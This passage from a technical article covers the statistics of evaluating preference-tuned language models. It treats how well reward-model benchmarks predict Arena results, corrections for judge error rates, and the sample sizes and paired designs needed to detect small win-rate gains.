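| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The untuned starting model scored 1178. Four of the nine tuned models scored lower, though their confidence intervals overlapped with its own. The best and worst tuned models were 44 Elo apart, which is about the smallest gap that the 500-judgement test can reliably detect. Even with about 2,000 votes per model, the experiment's 95% intervals extended about 10 Elo each way.

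Agreement with individual votes best predicted the Arena scores, while the rank correlation had almost no predictive value. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, ranked the 20 models almost exactly as people did but had the lowest accuracy on single pairs, and the model tuned on its scores did no better than the starting model. Over thousands of pairs, even a weak scorer can correctly rank models that differ widely in quality, but DPO learns from single pairs, so the scorer's mistakes on those pairs enter the training data.

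Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the Arena results. They found that a reward model's scores on its weaker categories of prompt were more informative than its average score, and using them raised the correlation for accuracy to a peak of 0.80. With only nine models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers had many combinations of measure and category to choose from. The result also depends heavily on the two Athene reward models, which some of the researchers had helped build. The correlation between accuracy and Arena score, calculated from the table, is 0.71 for all nine models and 0.28 without those two.

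An older benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), which covers chat, reasoning and safety, did worse. Among these reward models, higher scores on it went with lower Arena scores. Its successor, *RewardBench 2*, asks a reward model to pick the one good response out of four, mostly on prompts that earlier tests had not used. Scores averaged about 20 points lower than on the original. Some of that drop could come from the format, since a scorer that picks the better response in 90% of pairs would pick the good response out of four only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

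Malik and colleagues found that the new benchmark's usefulness depends on how the reward model is used. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses to questions from standard tests, their benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the test results. The researchers then trained a language model by reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks, and a comparable model tuned with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced results close to the DPO model's, so beyond a modest level, greater accuracy improved results little.

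Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. These had started from a different base model than the language model being trained. Results also fell when a reward model was trained on a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. They measured task performance at the best checkpoint of each run, so their results don't show which models people would prefer.

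Both experiments measure how useful a reward model is for training. Its ability to detect a small gain in a finished policy depends on its error rates on that policy's own responses, which neither benchmark measures.

### Correcting for measured error rates

If an evaluator knows the scorer's error rates, she can undo their effect on the average. Write p for the measured win rate and solve the earlier equation for the true one:

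true win rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. In the example with q₁ = 68% and q₀ = 72%, it corrects the misleading 48.8% to (0.488 + 0.72 − 1)/0.40 = 52%, the true value. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula needs a scorer that does better than chance. Otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

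An equivalent approach keeps the measured win rate unchanged and moves the threshold for "no gain". *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this for tests of whether a model's failure rate exceeds a limit. For a win rate, the threshold moves from 50% to ½ + (q₁ − q₀)/2, or 48% in the example. The measured 48.8% is above this threshold, which correctly indicates a gain.

The evaluator has to estimate q₁ and q₀ by comparing the scorer's verdicts with human labels on a calibration set. The variance of the corrected win rate ŵ is approximately

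[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − ŵ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + ŵ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where n is the number of verdicts in the test, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of calibration pairs in which people preferred the tuned and the baseline response. The first term in the numerator is ordinary sampling error. The other two come from uncertainty about the error rates, and more verdicts from the judge do not reduce them. The denominator enlarges everything. With both error rates at 30%, it multiplies the variance by 6.25, so the correction recovers the size of the gain but none of the precision lost to shrinkage.

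Suppose an evaluator has 500 human labels, split evenly, and unlimited verdicts from a judge that is right 70% of the time in both directions. The corrected win rate has a standard error of 5.1 points, compared with 2.2 points from counting the human labels alone. Near a 50% win rate, the correction gives a smaller error only if the judge is right on more than about 85% of pairs.

Lee and colleagues checked seven judges against this standard on Chatbot Arena comparisons, and none met it, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, so whether a judge meets the standard also depends on the task. When they used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the Arena win rates of six older models, the correction removed most of the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time. But those intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, far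 too wide to show a two-point gain. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference, another way of combining the same verdicts and labels, has a smaller variance in large samples.

Correcting for scorer error adds much less uncertainty when the scorer is accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge model to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge correctly identified 87.1% of matching pairs and 96.8% of non-matching pairs, and the main conclusions were the same with and without the correction.

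The correction also assumes that the error rates in the calibration set apply to the test. Reusing a judge's error rates from one model on another saves expensive human labels, but it can make the correction wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested judge models on answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-subject exam questions. On biology, the value of q₀ + q₁ − 1 for the judge Mistral Large was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, little better than guessing. In one biology comparison, a correction that used the same error rates for both models gave a difference with the wrong sign and a confidence interval that excluded zero.

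Small gains are especially vulnerable to errors in the judge's assumed accuracy. Suppose an evaluator believes a judge is right 70% of the time whichever model's response is better, but the true rates are 71% when the first model's is better and 69% when the second's is. Two equally good models then produce a measured win rate of 51% for the first, and correcting for the assumed accuracy raises it to 52.5%, even though the true rate is 50%. Fiedler recommends measuring error rates separately for each model before applying shared rates to both, and warns that comparisons between nearly equal models remain fragile even when the rates look similar.

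Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a fixed rule for settling disputes. Without that assumption, the correction can fail. In the example where 55% of people prefer B on every prompt, a scorer that follows the majority has q₁ = 1 and q₀ = 0, and the correction becomes zero divided by zero.

In the milder example, the perfect reward model agrees with about 74.5% of the votes for the tuned model's response and 70.5% of the votes for the baseline's. With those rates, the correction turns the measured win rate of 52.8% back into the tuned model's true 51.8% share of the votes. But the two rates differ only because the tuned model is better. If an evaluator measured them on pairs of responses from a single model, both would be about 73%. The corrected win rate would then be about 56%, more than three times as far above 50% as the true rate.

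## How many comparisons a small gain needs

If a judge is always right, the number of comparisons a test needs depends mostly on the size of the gain, and halving the gain quadruples that number. A judge that is right on 70% of pairs multiplies it by about six.

### From a win rate to a sample size

Suppose n people each compare one pair of responses, each on a new prompt, and nobody declares a tie. The measured win rate then has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, and a result is significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. If the true win rate is ½ + δ, results scatter around that value. For 80% of them to pass the threshold, the true value has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So

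δ ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n, which gives n ≈ 2.80²/(4δ²) ≈ 1.96/δ².

The value 2.80²/4 = 1.96 matches the significance threshold only by coincidence. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, giving n ≈ 2.63/δ².

| True win rate | Elo | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 196 | 263 |
| 55% | 35 | 785 | 1,050 |
| 53% | 21 | 2,180 | 2,920 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | 6,570 |
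| 51% | 7 | 19,600 | 26,300 |

Detecting the 20-Elo gain used as an example so far, which is a win rate of 52.8%, takes about 2,470 comparisons, roughly five times as many as the 500-judgement test. Detecting a 51% win rate takes more votes than Frick and colleagues collected for all twelve of their models.

An evaluator can easily plan a test half the size it should be by choosing n so that the gain she expects would just reach significance. This gives n ≈ 0.96/δ², or 2,400 comparisons for a 52% win rate, and half of all such tests would miss the gain.

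The required number of comparisons also rises with the number of models tested. A developer who tests ten variants against the same baseline, and wants no more than a 5% risk of any false alarm, can test each at the 0.5% level. That takes 3.33/δ² comparisons per variant, or 8,300 for a 52% win rate. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, a single comparison with 100 paired observations could detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, but a comparison within a table of all pairs of 37 models could detect only differences of at least 0.48. Detecting the smaller difference within the table would take about three times as much data.

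Ties also raise the number of comparisons needed, because the formula counts only decisive ones. Lee, whose study of human judgements supplied the preference margin δ, found that the median tie rate on Chatbot Arena was 11.4% for well-sampled pairs of models but 21.1% for pairs with a margin of 0.10 or less. At the higher rate, it takes about 6,200 votes to get 4,900 decisive comparisons. Counting each tie as half a win doesn't avoid this, because it shrinks both the margin and the spread of the votes. Similarly, in tests with right-or-wrong answers, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that questions both models get right, or both get wrong, don't show which is better. A gain of 3.0 points between two versions of a system that rarely disagreed was therefore stronger evidence than a gain of 3.5 points between two that disagreed often.

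### Comparing average scores

If the scorer gives numbers, the evaluator can compare average scores instead of counting wins. Let Δ be the true gain in mean score, and s the standard deviation across prompts of the difference between the two models' scores. The average difference over N prompts has a standard error of s/√N, and the same argument as before gives

N ≈ 7.85 (s/Δ)² for 80% power, or 10.5 (s/Δ)² for 90%.

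With 100 prompts and 80% power, the smallest detectable Δ is 0.28s, which matches the figure from *Plausible but Not Valid*.

Suppose each model writes one response per prompt, the scores of responses to one prompt are normal with standard deviation σ, and tuning raises every prompt's mean by 0.1σ. The difference between the two models' scores on a prompt then has variance 2σ², so N ≈ 7.85 × 2/0.01, or 1,570 prompts. Counting only which response in each pair scores higher requires 2,470 prompts, 57% more.

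The 57% increase holds for any small gain when the differences are normally distributed. A normal distribution with standard deviation s has a density of 1/(s√(2π)) at its centre, so moving its mean by a small Δ turns a share Δ/(s√(2π)) of the comparisons from losses into wins. Substituting this share for the margin δ in 1.96/δ² gives 12.3 (s/Δ)², which is π/2, or 1.57, times 7.85 (s/Δ)². The extra comparisons are needed because a win-or-loss verdict doesn't record by how much one response beat the other.

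If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the same tuning gives a 51.8% win rate, which takes about 6,000 human votes to detect. Detecting the same improvement takes 2,470 comparisons if the evaluator knows only which reward is higher, and 1,570 if the evaluator knows the true rewards. The 1,570 figure is a best case, because nobody knows the true rewards and a reward model's scores include the errors described in the previous section.

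Counting wins can also take fewer comparisons than averaging scores. If the score differences follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than the normal, it takes half as many. Reward scores with a few extreme values may be closer to this distribution.

### Judgements that share a prompt or a judge

These sample sizes assume independent judgements, each on a new prompt. If ten people judge the same unusual prompt, it affects ten judgements instead of one.

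When each prompt is judged more than once, the required sample grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per prompt and ρ is the correlation between two judgements on the same prompt. For example, if the true win rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, ρ is 0.2²/0.25 = 0.16. Ten judgements per prompt then give a design effect of 2.44, and detecting a 52% win rate takes 12,000 judgements instead of 4,900.

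Prompts can be related even when no two are identical. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 maths problems from a benchmark that generates many variants of each problem from a template. One small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants each of ten templates. The effect was milder on SWE-bench Verified, where 40 tasks from two software repositories gave about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random. Qiu could also use the results of ten earlier systems to predict the increase in standard deviation for a typical other system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories.

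A correlation that runs through all the judgements is worse, because it limits how much collecting more of them can help. If every two judgements have a correlation of ρ, a test can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent judgements. In one of Lee's examples, a correlation of 0.001 makes it impossible to detect a 55% win rate with 90% power, since that takes 1,051 independent judgements and the limit is 1,000. A shared shift with a standard deviation of 1.6 points would produce a correlation of 0.001, and one person's taste or one wording of the instructions could easily cause a shift of that size.

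Lee reports that allowing for correlation within prompts left the standard errors on Chatbot Arena unchanged. This was inevitable, because more than 99.9% of the prompts had only one vote for a given pair of models. The check doesn't test for correlation among votes by the same visitor.

### Margins in human preference data

Lee's *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* applies the 90% formula to two sets of human votes. The first covers the 34 model pairs on Chatbot Arena that have at least 200 decisive votes each. The second covers 15 pairs from MT-Bench, where several people judged each pair on a fixed set of questions.

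| | Arena margin | Judgements needed | MT-Bench margin | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.082 | 395 | 0.047 | 1,175 |
| 25th percentile | 0.190 | 73 | 0.187 | 75 |
| Median | 0.321 | 26 | 0.285 | 32 |
| Median of pairs within 0.10 | 0.072 | 506 | 0.037 | 1,878 |

The table doesn't support the abstract's claim that most comparisons have small margins and need far more judgements than people usually collect. Three quarters of the Arena pairs had a margin of at least 0.19, which takes 73 judgements or fewer to detect, and every pair had at least 200. Only six of the 34 pairs had margins within 0.10. Lee attributes the large margins to a selection effect, which is plausible, but it means the sample can't show how common small margins are among pairs with fewer votes.

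Lee's headline budget of at least 500 judgements for 90% power at margins of 0.10 or less also needs a correction. By the paper's own formula, a margin of 0.10 takes 263, and one of its figure captions gives about 300. The 500 applies to a margin of 0.072, the median of the six close pairs, so about half of them would need fewer. The estimates are also rough because there are so few pairs. Lee's 95% interval for the 10th percentile on Arena runs from 0.057 to 0.186, which corresponds to about 810 judgements down to 76.

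The MT-Bench margins in the table are smaller than the Arena margins in every row, contrary to the claim that curated benchmarks such as MT-Bench produce larger margins by reducing the variation between prompts by a factor of 1.5. A separate analysis with equal numbers of votes per pair did find differences easier to detect on MT-Bench, although it appears to have covered a much wider set of Arena pairs. The factor of 1.5 is also doubtful. Each Arena prompt has a single vote, so its win rate is either 0% or 100%, while several votes on each MT-Bench question average out to something in between. This makes the Arena win rates vary more, even if the models' true margins vary equally in both.

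Lee repeated the analysis on other data. Margins were within 0.10 for 14.2% of comparisons in Pick-a-Pic, a set of votes on generated images, and for 41% of model pairs in BigCodeArena, where people compare working programs. These percentages are rough estimates because some of the comparisons have as few as ten votes. With that few, two equally good models would show a margin above 0.10 about a third of the time.

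None of this affects the formula, which is standard statistics and doesn't depend on how often Arena pairs are close.

### Choosing where to spend the judgements

Lee proves a limit on how much it can help to use scarce judgements on the prompts that best separate the two models. Lee divides prompts into types, each with its own margin δᵢ, and measures information by KL divergence. One judgement on a type with margin δᵢ gives about 2δᵢ² nats of evidence that the models differ. That is 0.0008 nats at a 52% win rate and 0.02 nats at 60%, or 25 times as much.

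The theorem states that, apart from constant factors, no way of dividing the budget has a better worst case than giving each type judgements in proportion to its share of prompts. To prove it, Lee imagines an opponent who sees how the evaluator divided the budget and puts the whole difference between the models into the type with the fewest judgements relative to its share. Proportional allocation gives every type the same number of judgements relative to its share, so the opponent has no such type to target.

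Lee takes the result to mean that clever allocation can't make up for a weak test when the signal is spread evenly. That conclusion is right, but it follows more simply from the fact that when every type has the same margin, a judgement is equally informative whichever type it is used on. The worst case in the proof is the opposite, with all the signal in one type.

Lee shows that when the signal is concentrated, it can help to use part of the budget to find the informative types and the rest on those types alone. The benefit in real data was small. In a replay of the MT-Bench votes, this method raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, compared with the 5% rate at which two identical models would give a significant result. It brought no improvement on Arena.

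A gain concentrated on one kind of prompt takes far fewer comparisons to detect if the evaluator tests only those prompts. Suppose tuning gives a 60% win rate on one fifth of prompts and changes nothing elsewhere. The overall win rate is 52%, which takes 4,900 comparisons to detect, but 196 are enough on the affected fifth alone. Those 196 comparisons show only that people prefer the tuned model on that kind of prompt, not overall. A win rate of 47.5% on the remaining prompts would cancel the gain, and detecting a loss of that size takes another 3,100 comparisons. Lee's measure of signal doesn't show an overall preference either, because it squares the margins. A model that gains on half the prompts and loses equally on the rest has plenty of signal but no overall advantage.

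### A historical case: 93 wins out of 210

Between November 2019 and January 2020, the blogger Gwern used OpenAI's published code to tune a small GPT-2 model that wrote Irish folk tunes. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes 23 rounds of training and rating, in which he judged about 7,400 pairs of tunes over more than 40 hours. Training was unstable, and most runs ended with the model repeating a few notes. He stopped the last run before the repetition began and compared its tunes with the untuned model's, without knowing which was which. He reports that he rated about 200 pairs and preferred the tuned model "in 93 of 210 comparisons, or ~46%".

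The 46% figure doesn't match 93 out of 210, which is 44.3%. Ties may explain why about 200 pairs became 210 comparisons. His rating script recorded a tie as two ratings, one for each side, and he adapted the same script for the final test. Ten ties among 200 pairs would give 210 ratings, but the tuned model's share would then be 43.7% without the ties or 44.0% with each tie counted as half a win. He may instead have divided 93 by the number of pairs, since 93 out of 200 is 46.5%.

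A test of 210 comparisons has about 83% power against a true win rate of 60%, but only 30% against 55%, so it was likely to miss a modest gain. Even so, the observed win rate of 44.3% is strong evidence against a true rate of 55%. Its 95% interval runs from 37.7% to 51.1%, and if the true rate were 55%, a result this low would occur about once in a thousand tests.

The result counts against one final model, as rated by one person, rather than against preference tuning in general. The two models also used different sampling settings. The untuned model chose each symbol only from the most probable ones that together made up 95% of the probability, which tends to remove odd choices, while the tuned model sampled at a slightly reduced temperature. Gwern suspected that he had too few ratings to train a good reward model. Detecting a 55% win rate with 80% power would have required 785 pairs, or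 nearly nine hours of listening at his pace of 20 seconds per tune.

### How weak tests exaggerate

If the true win rate is 52%, the 500-judgement test has a power of about 15%. The observed rate must reach 54.4% to be significant, so any significant win overstates the true margin over 50% by a factor of at least 2.2. The average significant win shows a rate of 55.5%, which overstates the margin by a factor of 2.8.

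Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, named the two ways in which a significant result can mislead. A Type M error is an error of magnitude, measured by the factor by which significant results overstate the effect. A Type S error is a significant result with the wrong sign. Both depend only on the ratio of the true effect to the standard error, as *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) shows, so they can be worked out for any planned test. For a true win rate of 52%:

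| Comparisons | Power | Lowest significant win rate | Average overstatement of the margin | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 59.8% | 5.9× | 13% |
| 500 | 15% | 54.4% | 2.8× | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 24% | 53.1% | 2.0× | 0.3% |
| 2,000 | 43% | 52.2% | 1.5× | under 0.1% |
| 4,900 | 80% | 51.4% | 1.1× | under 0.1% |

At 50% power, the true effect lies exactly on the significance threshold. In a weaker test it lies below the threshold, so every significant result in the right direction overstates it. Clinical trials have the same problem. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that the median power of the trials it covers is 13%. At that power, significant results overstate the true effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found the same pattern in simulated comparisons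 of language-processing systems, with larger errors for smaller test sets and smaller differences.

A development team that keeps every change that passes the test will accumulate these errors. Suppose it tries 100 changes to a recipe, of which half give a true win rate of 52% and half do nothing, and tests each with 500 comparisons. It can expect about eight significant wins, one of them from a change that does nothing. The measured win rates of these eight will average about 5.5 points above 50%, while their true win rates will average about 1.7 points above. The team will also discard about 43 of the 50 changes that worked.

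A test planned from an exaggerated result will be too small. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes this as a common cause of failed replications in medicine. A team that plans from the typical significant result of 55.5% will calculate that 640 comparisons give 80% power, but their power to detect the true 52% is 17%.

A small pilot study can also mislead, even if nobody filters for significance. Lee recommends collecting 30 to 100 judgements, estimating the margin and putting it into the formula. In Lee's example, a 56% win rate in 50 judgements implies that the test needs 731 judgements. But the 95% interval for that pilot runs from about 42% to 70%. If the true win rate is 52%, about half of all 50-judgement pilots will show a win rate of at least 56% or at most 44%, and the formula will give 730 judgements or fewer when the test needs 6,570. Such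 a pilot can reveal a large gain, but for a small one it is safer to decide what margin would be worth having and plan the test to detect it.

### Power after the result is known

Calculating a test's power for the observed effect, as evaluators sometimes do to interpret a non-significant result, adds no information, because the p-value already determines this "observed power" for a given type of test. If the result is z standard errors from 50%, observed power is about Φ(|z| − 1.96), so it is 50% when p = 0.05 and lower for any non-significant result. Gwern's 93 wins out of 210 have a p-value of about 0.10, which gives an observed power of 38%.

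Observed power is also misleading when the result is significant. With a true win rate of 52% and 500 comparisons, a typical significant win has an observed power of about 70%, but an identical test has a 15% chance of also being significant. *The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability* (2017) argues more generally that researchers expect too many results to replicate when they judge from the observed effect or the p-value.

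Calculating power after a test is useful if the assumed effect comes from outside the test data, such as from earlier studies or a decision about what size of gain matters. Gelman and Carlin recommend such calculations both before and after collecting data. For example, a tuned model might win 55% of 500 comparisons when similar changes have usually given 51 to 53%. If the model's true win rate is also in that range, a significant result in a test this size would exaggerate the gain.

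*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a reply to their work, argues that these quantities don't help researchers design studies or interpret results. It recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of zero. A developer who doesn't care about gains below one percentage point would test whether the win rate exceeds 51%. If the true rate is 53%, that takes about 4,900 comparisons, as many as showing that a 52% rate differs from 50%. This test shows more clearly whether the gain is worth having, but it takes more than twice the 2,180 comparisons needed to show that a 53% rate is above 50%.

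### When the normal approximation fails

All these calculations treat a measured win rate as normally distributed, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this works for small samples. They simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and true success rates from 0 to 100%, then counted how often the usual 95% interval contained the true rate. It did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The interval fails most obviously at the extremes. If a model makes no errors in 100 attempts, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width.

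Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula that accounts for how the standard error depends on the true rate, or a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior. For no errors in 100 attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7%. They give no sample size above which the normal approximation becomes safe, and argue that the alternatives are as easy to compute and no worse in large samples.

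The usual 95% interval is most reliable for win rates near 50%. With 100 comparisons and a true rate of exactly 50%, it contains the true value 94.3% of the time. For Gwern's 210 comparisons, it differs from the Wilson interval by about a tenth of a percentage point at each end. A test large enough to detect a small gain in win rate will rarely have this problem.

The normal approximation matters more when a large test contains little relevant data. If two versions of a model disagree on only 11 of several hundred right-or-wrong questions, the comparison depends on those 11. If the tuned version is right on 9 of them, the normal approximation gives p = 0.035, while the exact binomial calculation gives p = 0.065. Breaking a large test into categories can also leave little relevant data in each one. For small tests with questions in related groups, Bowyer and colleagues found that even standard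 errors designed for grouped data were too small, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should.

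## Getting more precision from the same budget

Detecting a 52% win rate takes 4,900 independent human comparisons, more than most teams can afford for every change to a recipe. That number depends on the variance of each comparison as well as the size of the gain, and evaluators can often reduce the variance without paying for more judgements. How much this saves depends mostly on correlations they can estimate from a pilot test.

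### Comparing models on the same prompts

If two models answer the same N prompts and receive scores A and B, the difference between their average scores has a variance of

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / N.

An unpaired analysis ignores the covariance between the two models' scores, as if the models had answered different prompts. If the two sets of scores have equal variances and a correlation of ρ, it needs 1/(1 − ρ) times as many prompts as a paired analysis for the same precision, or twice as many at ρ = 0.5.

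Pairing two models' results by prompt helps when a reward model scores each model separately, or when a judge compares each with a third model. It adds nothing when a person chooses between the two models' responses to the same prompt, because that choice is already a paired comparison. The 3.6-point gap between DPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval was 2.0 standard errors, assuming independent errors. If their results had a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the gap would be 2.9 standard errors. Neither figure includes run-to-run variation.

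Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the saving from pairing in 40 comparisons among five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using four right-or-wrong tests. An unpaired analysis needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one, and the middle half of the comparisons fell between 1.60 and 2.75 times. These figures closely match 1/(1 − ρ).

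Pairing saved less on other data. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared translation systems by their human ratings. Pairing reduced the number of ratings needed by an average factor of 2.3 to 2.8 on three datasets, but by only 1.2 on two others. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) tested six models on 1,497 questions. Pairing reduced the standard error of the difference between two models from about 1.6 points to 1.3, and five of the 15 model pairs differed significantly with or without pairing.

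Comparing the models on the same prompts adds little precision when they score poorly on different prompts, or when most of the noise comes from variation among responses to the same prompt. Pairing can't cancel that variation because the two models sample their responses independently, so only their average scores on each prompt can be correlated.

### Two formulas that are the same

Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* had already set out paired analysis for language models in 2024. Its formula for the number of questions is

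n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

δ is the difference to detect, and the squared sum of z-values is 7.85 for 80% power at the 5% significance level. The term ω² is the variance of the true difference across prompts, written τ² above. The other two terms are each model's response variance divided by its number of responses per prompt.

Kotawala mistakenly describes this formula as unpaired. Miller states that it assumes a paired analysis, and ω² subtracts the covariance between the models. With one response per prompt, the bracketed term equals the variance of the observed difference, so the two formulas are identical. The 2.15-fold saving holds against unpaired analysis, but not against Miller's method.

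Miller's example contains an arithmetic error. It assumes two models whose scores are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and gives ω² as 1/9. The correct value is 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12, so pairing halves the variance instead of reducing it by a third. With this value, detecting a 3-point difference takes 727 questions instead of 969. The minimum detectable effects quoted earlier from this paper should also be corrected, from 13.2% to 12.9% with one answer per question and from 7.5% to 6.8% with ten.

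### The resolution ratio

Kotawala proposes that leaderboards report a resolution ratio, q = N/N*, where N is the number of questions in the test and N* is the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. Eleven of the 40 comparisons had a ratio below 1, including all seven with gaps of 2 points or less. One gap of 0.46 points over 10,042 questions had a p-value of 0.049 but a ratio of about 0.5.

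Any result that just reaches significance has a ratio of about one half, because q is the squared z-score divided by 7.85. As Kotawala acknowledges, the ratio for a single pair adds no information to the p-value. It is above 1 exactly when the "observed power" discussed earlier is above 80%, so it has the same weakness. The formula for N* is more useful before a test, with a gain that the evaluator chooses. Kotawala checked it by resampling three real pairs at the recommended sizes, and the tests detected the gap 80 to 83% of the time. However, those gaps were 6 to 10 points, much larger than the gains that are hard to detect.

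Kotawala also warns of a mistake that halves the planned sample. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation (ρ) of 0.30, a paired test needs 1,028 questions. A developer with only an unpaired calculator might multiply its per-model figure by 1 − ρ. Kotawala reports that Cohen's textbook formula, G*Power and R's pwr package all give 736, which becomes 515. This is about half the correct number because 736 accounts for the variance of only one model's score.

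The algebra is right, but the calculators don't seem to be at fault, at least in R's case. An unpaired test with 736 questions per model would have only about 51% power. R's two-sample function gives about 1,471, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives the correct answer of 1,030. The safest course is to skip the adjustment and calculate the variance of the paired differences directly from pilot data.

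### Related prompts

Paired differences can still be correlated between prompts, for instance when several questions concern the same passage, so Miller recommends a clustered standard error. To compute it, the evaluator subtracts the average difference from each prompt's difference, adds up the results within each group and squares each group's total. The evaluator then adds up the squares, takes the square root and divides it by N. For one model's score on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

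A comparison that looks secure can become inconclusive once the questions are grouped. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, into their 14 subjects. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart, but the lead was concentrated in certain subjects, so grouping raised the number of questions needed to distinguish them from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contains.

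This adjustment is appropriate if the claim is about academic subjects in general, with these 14 as a sample. If the claim is only about these 14 subjects in these proportions, differences between them are not sampling error, and treating the subjects as fixed gives a slightly smaller standard error than ignoring subject altogether. The same choice arises in preference tuning, where a developer who knows what share of users' prompts concern code, cooking and poetry can fix those shares in the test to remove one source of prompt noise.

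### How many responses per prompt?

An evaluator with a fixed budget can buy more prompts or more responses to each. Let c_p be the cost of a new prompt and c_r the cost of generating and scoring one response. A prompt with K responses from each of two models costs c_p + 2Kc_r, so a budget C pays for C/(c_p + 2Kc_r) prompts. Putting this number into the earlier formula for the variance of a measured gain gives

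(τ² + 2σ²/K)(c_p + 2Kc_r) / C.

Only two terms of the product depend on K. One is 2τ²c_rK, which rises with K, and the other is 2σ²c_p/K, which falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best choice is

K = (σ/τ) √(c_p/c_r),

rounded to a whole number of at least 1. More responses are worth buying when prompts are expensive, or when responses to one prompt vary much more than the gain varies between prompts.

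If new prompts are free, the formula gives zero, so one response per prompt from each model is best. In the running example, where σ = 1 and τ = 0.3, a budget of 8,000 responses covers either 500 prompts with eight responses from each model, for a standard error of 0.026, or 4,000 prompts with one response from each, for a standard error of 0.023. The table shows the budget a poor choice of K needs in that example, as a multiple of what the best K needs for the same precision.

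| Cost of a prompt, in responses | Best K | Budget at K = 1 | Budget at K = 8 | Budget at K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0× | 1.3× | 2.3× |
| 1 | 3 | 1.2× | 1.1× | 1.9× |
| 10 | 10 or 11 | 2.9× | 1.0× | 1.3× |

A company with millions of logged user prompts is close to the first row. Anyone who pays people to judge is also close to it, because a judge's time usually costs more than a prompt. An evaluator who pays experts to write prompts may be nearer the last row, where using one response per prompt wastes most of the budget.

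Many tests use a fixed set of prompts, so any extra budget can only go toward more responses per prompt. In the example with 500 prompts, response noise falls to the level of prompt noise at K = 22, where the standard error is 0.019. Beyond that point, the benefit of adding responses shrinks quickly.

Pairing makes extra responses more useful because it removes part of the prompt noise. In Miller's example of a test whose questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, four answers per question halve the variance of one model's score, and unlimited answers cut it by two thirds. For the difference between two such models with a correlation of 0.5, the corrected formula gives a 60% reduction with four answers and 80% with unlimited answers.

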